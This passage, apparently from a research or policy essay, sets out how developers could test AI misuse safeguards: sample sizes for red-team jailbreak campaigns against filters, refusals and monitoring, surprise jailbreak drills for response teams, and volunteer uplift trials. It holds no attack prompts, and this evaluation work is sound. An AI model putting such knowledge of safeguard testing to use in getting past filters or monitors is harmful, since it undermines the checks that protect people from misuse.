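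Such a trial would be expensive. In the invented example, attackers have a 24 percent chance of success against the filter and refusals, and a 12 percent chance against the filter and monitoring. The developer would need about 157 campaigns against each plan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each campaign took two weeks of full-time work, the trial would take about 25,000 hours, over fourteen times as long as testers spent on Anthropic's newest filter. Distinguishing 12 percent from 16.8 percent would take about 840 campaigns per plan. AI agents could run many of the attacks more cheaply, but the developer would have to check on a smaller sample that human attackers succeed against the same plans as the agents do.

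The response stage needs its own test. A developer could have a trusted tester use a new jailbreak without warning the response team, then record how long the team takes to notice it, fix it and stop close variations. Repeated drills would provide measured response times to use instead of guesses. They would also show whether the team can handle several attacks at once, which modellers usually assume in the three-stage game.

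To connect a bypass to harm, researchers could ask volunteers to attempt a safe substitute for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network. They would randomly assign each volunteer to use no AI, the protected model, the same model without safeguards, or an open-weight model. Comparing the unprotected model with no AI would show how much the AI helps. Comparing the protected model with the open-weight model would show whether attackers have a reason to switch. Because the trial would measure task completion, it would also reflect the effects of partial help and poor answers, which a test of filters alone can miss.

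For common crimes such as fraud, researchers could use records of victims' losses to estimate the damage from a completed attack. For less dangerous misuse, a developer could also apply a new safeguard to a random half of accounts first. It would need to measure misuse the same way in both halves, for instance by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations. Otherwise, a safeguard that detects more misuse would make its own half look worse. Attackers with accounts in both halves could still move between them and distort the result.

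No ethical trial can measure the damage from a biological attack, and there are too few past cases to estimate it well. The model's damage estimate would still depend on expert judgement even after all its other parts had been tested.
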